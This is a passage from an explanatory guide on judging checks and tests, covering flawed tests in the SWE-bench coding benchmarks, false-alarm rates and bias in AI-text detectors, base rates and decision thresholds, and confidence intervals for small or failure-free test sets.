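SWE-Bench Pro is a more difficult benchmark, on which the best agent resolved only 45.9% of issues, but its tests were no better. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, the average score fell by 16.5 points.

#### Check the judge too

Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. When Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand, they found 53 tasks in which at least one test still required a detail specific to the human patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. If the 53 tasks are excluded, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, which is a safer figure for anyone who doubts the corrections.

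The human solution can itself be wrong. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written code with developers' own changes to eight open-source projects. One task was to write a function that returns the number of elements in a JSON object, or 0 if its input is not a JSON object. The developer's version returned −1 for non-objects, while all three language models followed the description and returned 0. The models' code failed to compile for other reasons, but a judge that used the developer's version as the standard would also have marked the correct 0 as an error.

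Even a judge that makes no such mistakes finds only the faults it looks for. UTBoost, an earlier system that also added tests to SWE-bench Verified, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. That result alone might have suggested that the original tests were nearly perfect. If a stricter judge's rejections are sound, the original tests miss faults at least as often as its rate indicates.

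### Review a random sample of passed items

Measuring how many errors reach the people who rely on a check requires items from live use, because planted errors and benchmark patches only show how the check performs under test conditions.

In the earlier example, the existence checker flagged 46 of 1,000 citations, and a review of the flags would find that 29 of them were faulty. The editor then draws 100 of the 954 passed citations at random and has an expert read the sources. Suppose the expert finds 13 faulty citations. The estimated remaining error rate is 13%, which implies about 124 faulty citations among all 954. The estimated detection rate is therefore 29 / (29 + 124), or 19%. Both estimates are close to the true values of 12.7% and 19.3%, which the editor would not know.

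The sample has to be random. Citations that look suspicious or that readers have complained about are easier to collect, but we can learn little about the rest from them. Complaints are especially misleading for faults such as a source that doesn't support the claim, because few readers check the source.

An expert who knows that a citation has passed may read it less carefully. The editor can reduce this risk by mixing some flagged citations into the sample and hiding the checker's results. Including a few citations already known to be faulty would also show how many of those the expert misses.

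It is worth confirming that the check examined every item recorded as a pass. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which a weak claim turned into a stronger one, including a software release gate that passed on checks that had never run. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have revealed the problem. For the citation checker, a simple test would be to compare the number of citations in the report with the number of searches in the log.

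Random samples are inefficient when faults are rare. If one passed item in 500 is faulty, a sample of 100 will probably contain no faults, and the reviewer will learn only that the fault rate is not very high. For a rare fault with serious consequences, planted errors provide more information for the same effort. Some faults show up only over time, such as a program gradually running out of memory, so reviewing the same sample again some months later may find errors that the first review missed.

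### Code coverage is a weak substitute

All three methods take work, so developers often rely on code coverage, which a tool can measure automatically. A coverage report is useful because it shows which code the tests never run, and tests cannot find bugs in that code. But a test can run a line without checking its result, as the Django flush test showed.

Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how closely coverage follows detection in five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. For each program, they assembled smaller suites at random from the developers' tests. They made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for 31,000 suites in all. They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

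Across test suites of all sizes, coverage had a moderate to high correlation with the number of mutants killed. Much of this came from the number of tests, since adding a test tends to raise both. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was usually only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches or combinations of conditions instead of lines, did hardly any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested parts of a program but should not be used as a quality target.

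Other studies are more favourable to coverage. Eight of the earlier studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed had found some relationship between coverage and effectiveness that did not depend on the number of tests, although mostly in small programs. Kochhar and colleagues later used the development history of two real systems. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that they found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one system and a strong correlation in the other. So coverage is some indication of how well tests detect errors, but how good an indication varies between settings.

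In the stronger test suite for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had yet run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251. Most of the improvement after the first step came from better tests of code the suite already ran.

#### Tests written by language models

In a replication published in October 2026, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen tested whether the findings of 2014 also apply to tests that language models write. They used real bugs as well as mutants. The real bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects that contains the faulty and the repaired version of each program. They selected 318 methods (small units of a program) that had contained a bug, and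 had 11 language models write tests for them. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there were 13 configurations, which together produced more than 100,000 tests. A test detected the bug if it passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

When the models wrote their tests from the repaired code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also tended to detect a larger share of the bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and it was just as high when Zhao and colleagues limited every suite to ten tests. Mutation scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected.

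Among test suites from the same model, however, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2. Coverage could help a company choose which model should write its tests, but it would be very little help in finding that model's weak suites. Even the evidence for using it to choose a model comes from only 13 data points, with one programming language and one way of prompting.

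The number of tests mattered much less than in the 2014 study. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the suites were built. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew tests at random from a whole project, so a larger suite reached more of the program. A language model writes all its tests for one method, and may write more simply because that method needs more.

When the models wrote their tests from the faulty code instead, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, both within and between models. One bug shows how this can happen. A Java method was supposed to check whether two pieces of text have the same content, even if the program stores them as different types of object. The faulty version treated "abc" stored as an ordinary string and "abc" stored in a text buffer as different. When a language model was given the repaired code, it wrote a test that checks that the two are equal,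 but when it was given the faulty code, it wrote one that checks that they are unequal. The second test runs the faulty line and so adds to the coverage, but it passes while the bug is present and would fail if someone repaired it.

Mutation testing doesn't help here. It requires a test suite that passes on the unaltered program, so a developer would first have to discard any failing test, including those that found the bug.

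This matters when an AI system writes both a program and its tests, because the code may already be wrong when testing starts. Zhao and colleagues recommend directly measuring how often a model's tests expose bugs in the code it receives. They also cite earlier work in which documentation helped models infer what a program was supposed to do, so the model should receive a description of the intended behaviour along with the code.

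## Work out what a flag or a pass is worth

Planting errors and reviewing passed items produce rates that describe the check, but someone acting on a single result needs to know how likely that item is to be faulty. A teacher whose detector has flagged an essay needs the probability that an AI system wrote it, and an editor needs the probability that a citation is faulty even though it passed. Both probabilities depend on how common faults were before the check ran, as well as on how good the check is.

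### From counts to formulas

Suppose a university runs a detector of AI-written text on 100,000 essays, and 2% of them are AI-written. The detector flags 98% of the AI-written essays and 1% of the human-written ones.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,960 | 980 | 2,940 |
| **Passed** | 40 | 97,020 | 97,060 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,940 flagged essays, 1,960 are AI-written, so a flag is right 67% of the time. Of the 97,060 that pass, 40 are AI-written, so a pass is wrong 0.04% of the time.

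The same calculation works for any check. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the check flags. (The letter *f* had a different meaning in the formula for imperfect judges.) Faulty items make up a share *b* of the total and the check flags a share *d* of them, so caught faults make up *bd* of all items. Sound items make up 1 − *b*, so false alarms make up (1 − *b*)*f*. The chance that a flagged item is faulty is therefore

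*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Statisticians call this the positive predictive value, and computer scientists call it precision. By the same reasoning, misses make up *b*(1 − *d*) of all items and correct passes make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*), so the remaining error rate is

*b*(1 − *d*) / (*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

Here is the same detector at three base rates, again with 100,000 essays:

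| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,600 | 800 | 96% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 980 | 67% | 0.04% |
| 0.2% | 196 | 998 | 16% | 0.004% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because most of the essays are human-written in every row. The number of correct flags falls in proportion to the base rate, and at 0.2% about five flags in six are wrong. Passes look more reliable as the base rate falls, but mostly because more of the essays are human-written to begin with. At 0.2%, an essay picked without any check would be human-written 99.8% of the time.

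Odds make the arithmetic easier in your head. At a base rate of 2%, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 49. A flag from this detector multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*, which is 98, giving 98 to 49, or 2 to 1. A pass multiplies the original odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), or about one fiftieth. A flag is more likely to be wrong than right whenever the base rate is below *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 1% here.

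When faults are rare, the chance that a flag is right depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. At a base rate of 0.2%, perfect detection would raise that chance only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 95%.

### Put the right detection rate into the formula

The *d* in these formulas has to cover every kind of fault the user cares about. In the example of the 1,000 citations, the existence checker's *d* is therefore its overall rate of 19.3%, which is low because its coverage is narrow, rather than the 96.7% it achieves on invented sources. Its false-alarm rate is 2%, and the base rate is 15%.

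An editor who put 96.7% into the formulas by mistake would expect a flag to be right 90% of the time and only 0.6% of the passed citations to be faulty. With the correct *d*, the figures are 63% and 12.7%. The mistake makes the editor's estimate for flags somewhat too high, but it makes passed citations seem about twenty times less likely to be faulty than they are.

Many checks detect several classes of fault, some better than others, so *d* is an average weighted by how common each class is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors of AI-written text. One of them, Pangram, caught all 297 passages that AI models wrote from a prompt of a few words. It missed 30 of another 297 that the models wrote after being given five samples of an author's work and told to imitate the style.

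Pangram detects about 99% of AI-written texts if one in ten is an imitation of this kind, and about 95% if half are. Imitations of scientific writing were even harder to detect, and Pangram missed 25 of 99. The detection rate to use therefore depends on what people are submitting, and it will fall if they learn that imitation works.

### How often AI-text detectors flag human writing

An instructor who pastes an essay into a detector may see the result "98% AI-generated". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks whether such a number means the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing. It can't be the probability that this student used AI unless it accounts for how many students in the class use it, and the text of one essay doesn't contain that information.

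The formulas need a false-alarm rate, which can be measured by running a detector on human writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because almost any flag on it must be wrong. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 older passages from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés. The three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, had false-alarm rates below 1%, according to Chicago Booth, Jabarian and Imas's business school. BFI's summary of the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports false-alarm rates of up to 78% for free, open-source detectors.

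Later tests of the commercial tools broadly agree. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false alarms from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, but a test that small cannot reliably distinguish a rate of zero from 1%.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the three admissions cycles from 2020 to 2022, GPTZero gave between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays its strictest label, "AI written" with high confidence. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay was higher, between 0.5% and 1.4%.

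If a detector has a false-alarm rate of *f* and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* honest essays is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a student who submits 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Errors may not be independent, because a detector could react to something in a student's usual style. Fewer students would then receive a false alarm, but some of them would receive several, and a teacher might wrongly treat the second as confirmation of the first.

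The admissions data also show how much the base rate matters. In 2020 every flag was presumably wrong, since applicants had no ChatGPT to use. In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56.1% of applicants. We don't know how many of them used AI, but in the earlier years GPTZero wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants. At that rate, false alarms should affect at most 0.8% of all applicants in 2025, or 1.4% of those flagged (0.8 / 56.1).

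Even when the base rate is unknown, the share of flags that are wrong cannot exceed the false-alarm rate divided by the share of items flagged. This limit assumes that the false-alarm rate has stayed the same. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) mentions that the rate could change if people start to write more like AI because they read so much of it.

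A school where few students use AI is in a very different position from this admissions office. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that Turnitin, whose detector is common in education, states a false-alarm rate below 1% per document and below 4% per sentence. If the true rate per document were close to 1%, a million human-written essays would produce about 10,000 wrongful flags. At 4% per sentence, a human-written essay of 50 sentences would have two highlighted on average, so a couple of highlighted sentences are very weak evidence of AI use.

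### Whom the false alarms fall on

Some people who write their own work are more likely than others to get a false alarm. The best-known evidence concerns people writing in a second language. Schnell recounts a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. The average false-alarm rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

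Those figures are a poor guide to the leading commercial detectors of 2026. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that the dataset was small, and the detectors have since changed. Isley and colleagues looked for the same bias in their admissions essays and found no evidence of a higher false-alarm rate among international applicants or those who submitted English test scores.

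False alarms are still a worry with freely available detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0.0% for the detector Binoculars to 100% for one that measures only how predictable each word is. The researchers also retested each manuscript after a native speaker had edited it. Editing lowered the false-alarm rate of one detector, MAGE, by at least nine percentage points and raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, by at least five.

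These results show that wording affects the detectors even when the author and content stay the same. The study included no manuscripts by native writers, so we can't conclude from it that non-native writers fare worse. It also tested no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the data.

A detector's error rate also depends on genre and length. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction. Its false-alarm rate was 10% for fiction and 1% for blogs and scientific writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* reports that detection performance drops sharply on short responses because they contain too little information about style. A school that sets short-answer questions should not rely on a rate measured on essays.

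Other flags are correct about the wording but wrong about what the institution wants to know. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a detector's single score does not separate fully AI-generated prose from AI-assisted prose. Jessica imagines a conference where 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A detector that is always right about the wording flags the last two groups, or 60% of authors. If the conference wants to reject only papers without human ideas, a third of those flags are wrong.

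In the formulas, *f* has gone from 0 to 33%, because 60 of every hundred authors have acceptable papers and the detector flags 20 of those 60. Jessica chose these shares for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. In the case that prompted the post, the NeurIPS conference rejected 18% of submissions to its position-paper track because Pangram had labelled them fully AI-generated. The conference's rules required papers to be substantially written by humans, so a flag was at least evidence that a paper had broken them.

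### Benchmarks also reject correct answers

A test suite raises a false alarm when it fails a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

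In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required some detail that the description did not. One of these problems is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that was not in the description. For example, the human patch for a bug in the mathematics library SymPy also fixed two other bugs, and the tests check all three although the description mentions only one. The other seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

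METR's maintainers, by contrast, found only one issue out of 27 where the grader had rejected a valid patch. These results are compatible because they measure different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 59.4% | Problems with flawed tests or descriptions, most of which could make a correct solution fail | 138 problems that a strong model often failed |
| METR's 1 in 27 | Issues on which the grader rejected a valid patch | 27 issues with failing patches that maintainers reviewed |
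| False-alarm rate, *f* | Correct solutions that the tests reject | All correct solutions |

Neither study measured *f*. OpenAI audited problems that models kept failing, where flawed tests were likely because they are one cause of such failures. If the 362 problems outside the audit had no flaws, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR's sample was small and not random.

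A test that could reject a correct solution also changes a result only when somebody submits a solution it would wrongly reject. The submitted patch may be wrong anyway, or its author may happen to choose the expected function name. The model may even have memorised the answer, which can hide the flaw in the test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems rated almost impossible in the audit. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a particular version of Django had added it.

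The model's ability also matters because it sets the base rate of wrong solutions. A grader might reject 80% of wrong solutions and 5% of correct ones. If a weak model solves 30 problems in 100, the grader rejects 56 wrong solutions and 1.5 correct ones on average, so about 3% of the rejections are mistakes. If a strong model solves 90, the grader rejects 8 wrong solutions and 4.5 correct ones, so 36% of the rejections are mistakes. A grader flaw that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore account for many of the failures recorded for the best models.

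OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and confirmed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, with five engineers per task, the engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the totals leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

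"Broken" also covers errors in both directions. Overly strict tests and incomplete instructions cause false alarms, but OpenAI also counted tests that check too little and let wrong solutions pass. The engineers named such weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Models can also pass broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, at least one task in ten was both broken and passed. We therefore can't correct a model's score by adding 30 points, or even tell from these totals whether its true score is higher or lower.

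### Where to set the threshold

Many checks score each item and flag those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but tends to let more faults through.

Isley and colleagues also tried a looser rule on the admissions essays, which counted GPTZero's "mixed" label, for text by both a human and an AI system, and accepted any level of confidence. The share of applicants flagged in 2025 rose from 56.1% to 75.6%, but the false-alarm rate among applicants from before ChatGPT rose from an average of 0.8% to about 6%. Some of the additional applicants flagged in 2025 will have used AI for part of an essay, which the programme also prohibited.

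The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how much harm each does. A false accusation of cheating can damage a student's career, while a missed case gives one student an unfair grade and weakens the rule for everyone. For the citation checker, a miss is the worse mistake because it may mislead every reader, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes of an editor's time.

To turn these costs into a rule, let *p* be the chance that a flagged item is faulty, *A* the cost of acting against a sound item, and *M* the cost of letting a faulty one through. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and not acting costs *pM*. Acting is therefore better when

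*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

Jessica supposes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, so *p* must exceed two thirds for a flag alone to justify rejection. In the conference example *p* is almost exactly two thirds, so the decision could go either way. If another 5% of authors used AI to write up their own ideas instead of writing the papers themselves, *p* would fall to 62%, which is too low.

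If a university considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a missed case, *p* must exceed 95% to justify an accusation. The detector that catches 98% of cases and has a 1% false alarm rate meets that standard at a base rate of 20% but not at 2%. The university could still use the flag as a reason to read the essay again, since a false alarm would then do much less harm.

Software often suggests a threshold, but it may not reflect how bad each kind of error is in the user's situation. One common method, which Jabarian and Imas used to compare detectors on equal terms, selects the threshold with the largest difference between *d* and *f*. The method doesn't account for the base rate. Suppose a lower threshold raises *d* from 90% to 98% and *f* from 0.1% to 1%. The difference grows from 89.9 to 97 points, so the method selects the lower threshold. With 100,000 essays and a base rate of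 0.2%, the lower threshold catches 16 more AI-written essays but also flags about 900 more essays by honest students.

Jabarian and Imas also propose a method that better suits a case like this. The institution first decides the highest false-alarm rate it will tolerate, then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay below it. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram met a 0.5% limit without losing accuracy.

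### When people stop responding to flags

All these calculations assume that people respond to every flag in the same way. If most flags are wrong, they may stop paying attention. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest trace of smoke. It misses fewer fires than a less sensitive alarm, but its owners may learn to ignore it and end up less safe.

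The effective detection rate is then *d* multiplied by the share of correct flags that people act on. If a check detects 98% of faults but people act on only half of its correct flags, 49% of faults get attention. If a higher threshold lowered detection to 80% but people then acted on 90% of the correct flags, 72% of faults would get attention. These numbers are invented, but a team can find its own share by recording how often reviewers dismiss correct flags.

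False alarms can also distract people from faults that the check missed. Gadala and colleagues cite research on breast X-rays in which more false prompts led readers to miss more signs of possible cancer elsewhere in the image. But a false alarm on something that closely resembles a fault can help users understand what the tool is looking for.

Gadala and colleagues tested whether one threshold suits everyone by asking 47 people, mostly students, to correct spelling errors with a simulated spelling checker. It highlighted suspicious words in red but offered no corrections. Each participant edited two easy and two difficult passages, using a sensitive setting for one of each pair and a more selective setting for the other.

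An easy passage contained 13 errors. The sensitive setting highlighted all 13, along with 9 correct words, and the selective setting highlighted 7 errors and 3 correct words. Each setting therefore made nine mistakes, but all nine were false alarms in the sensitive setting, while six were missed errors in the selective one.

Averaged over all participants, the setting made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the selective one, and 11.6 and 12.0 in a difficult passage. The averages concealed opposite effects:

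| | Easy passages | Difficult passages |
|---|---|---|
| **More skilled editors** | Sensitive setting better, with 30% fewer errors | Almost no difference |
| **Less skilled editors** | Selective setting better | Sensitive setting better |

Perhaps the skilled editors gained from the extra highlighting because they could recognise a false alarm in an easy text, while the less skilled ones sometimes changed words that were already right. The experiment was small, and the pattern for easy passages was statistically significant in only one of four analyses, which measured skill by the errors people left in these same passages. The evidence that the best setting depends on skill and difficulty together was stronger, with three of four analyses significant. Gadala and colleagues do not expect the same pattern with every tool and recommend measuring each one with its own users and realistic tasks.

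Letting users choose their own threshold does not reliably replace such measurements. Of the 47 participants, 35 preferred one setting to the other, but they were not significantly more likely to prefer the one they had made fewer errors with.

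## Choose the size and make-up of the test set

The formulas for how much to trust a flag or a pass treat the detection rate and the false-alarm rate as known. In practice, both are estimates from a test set, and a different set would have given different numbers. How far off they may be depends on how many items the set contains, how closely the items are related, and how well they resemble the work the check will be used on.

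### What 45 out of 50 can support

Suppose a citation checker gives the right result on 45 of 50 citations, a score of 90%. A checker that is right only 85% of the time would score at least that high on about one in five sets of 50 citations. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for the true rate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate 95% of the time.

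The Wilson interval is a good choice for a score of this kind. If *p̂* is the observed share of correct results, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 45 out of 50, the formula gives an interval of 79% to 96%. The interval contains every possible true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error for a set of *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving the resulting quadratic equation for *p* gives its two ends.

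Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many test items. At a score of 90%, for example, the interval is 85% to 93% with 200 items and 88% to 92% with 1,000.

The *n* in the formula counts only the items the rate is calculated from. If a test set of 1,000 essays contains 20 written by AI and a detector catches 18 of them, its detection rate is 90%, with an interval of 70% to 97%. The 980 human-written essays help measure the false-alarm rate but don't affect the detection rate or its interval.

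### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

Most published error bars come from a simpler formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. It also calculates the standard error from the observed score as if it were the true rate. This makes the error bars too small or puts them in the wrong place near 0% or 100%.

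| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |
| 49 of 50 | 94% to 102% | 90% to 99.6% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

The usual formula for a 95% interval is unreliable on small test sets. If a system gets all 50 items right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the system could never fail. If it gets 49 right, the interval extends to about 102%, which is impossible. The intervals can also be too narrow when the scores are less extreme. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated test results for systems with a known true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow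 on small sets.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The simplest Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *S* correct results in *N* items, the distribution for the accuracy becomes Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 45 correct out of 50, this interval is almost the same as Wilson's.

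The paper's full title warns against using the usual formula with "fewer than a few hundred" items, but the paper gives no exact cut-off because the number needed depends on the data. You don't need one, because the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and perform no worse on large sets.

### Comparing two scores

Suppose checker A is right on 45 of 50 citations and checker B is right on 41 of the same 50. They disagree about only four citations, and A is right about all four. Comparing the checkers item by item removes some of the noise, since a hard citation is usually hard for both. Even so, four disagreements are weak evidence for choosing A. If the checkers were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The usual formula makes the evidence look stronger, because it puts A's advantage between 0.4 and 15.6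 percentage points, a range that excludes zero.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual intervals performed badly in paired comparisons like this one, and recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account.

An inconclusive comparison is also not evidence that two things are equal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work that could be misused. Four of the 77 participants who could use language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only ordinary internet resources (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

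With only nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to find a significant difference unless the models had a very large effect. Wilson's method gives a range for the difference in completion rate, from about 10 percentage points lower with the models to 7 points higher. An increase of 7 points would double the completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group.

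A second analysis combined results from the individual tasks, where successes were more common. It estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have made novices somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The trial supports neither the conclusion that AI gave no help nor the conclusion that it raised success by 40%.

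Anyone who wants to show that an effect is negligible should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall below that size. If a 1.5-fold increase would be a concern, an interval ending at 2.62 does not rule it out. The trial's models also date from mid-2025, and a confidence interval does not account for differences between those models and later ones.

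### When nothing goes wrong

For safety tests, the best possible result is no failures at all. If each output fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of 50 clean outputs is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. As *p* rises, this chance falls, and we can take as the upper limit the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

If the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than one set of 50 in twenty would be clean. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. It puts the limit for 50 clean trials at 6%. (The Wilson interval for the same result reaches 7.1%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.)

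In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials.

Reversing the calculation gives the number of clean trials needed to support a claim with 95% confidence. The last column assumes that an expert needs ten minutes to judge each output.

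| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| Below 0.001% | 299,572 | 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years |

The last row is one failure in 100,000, a rate that sometimes appears in advertising.

These numbers apply only if no trial fails, so a system's failure rate has to be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails 0.5% of the time meets the claim "below 1%" but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 475 trials in total. It therefore makes sense to plan a larger test from the start and decide in advance how many failures to allow.

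The limit of 3/*n* is the highest plausible failure rate given the data, and it is usually well above the best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers may compare this limit for one option with a different kind of estimate for another. Suppose system A has no failures in 50 trials and system B has one in 50. Someone who assigns A the rule-of-three limit of 6% and B its observed rate of 2% would choose B, although B has the worse record.

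The meaning of a clean result also depends on how thoroughly someone looked for failures. When a medical study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. If an automated check with detection rate *d* judges the trials, the chance that a trial produces a flag is only *pd*, and the limit becomes roughly 3/(*nd*). The existence checker from the citation example has an overall detection rate of 19.3%, so if it flagged none of 300 citations, the limit would be 5.2% rather than the 1% given by 3/*n*.

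### Very low failure rates are out of reach

For aircraft controls, nuclear plants and similar systems, even 300,000 clean trials would be far too few. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program would run for ten billion hours on average before its first failure. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate, and waiting for three would triple the time.

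The requirement is less extravagant than it may sound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

They also calculated what a user can conclude from a period without failures. Suppose the program has run cleanly for *t*₀ hours, its failure rate is constant, and the user had no prior idea of what that rate might be. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

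*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

Removing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures is evidence that it hasn't. Trials from before a repair therefore don't count in full towards a claim about the repaired program.

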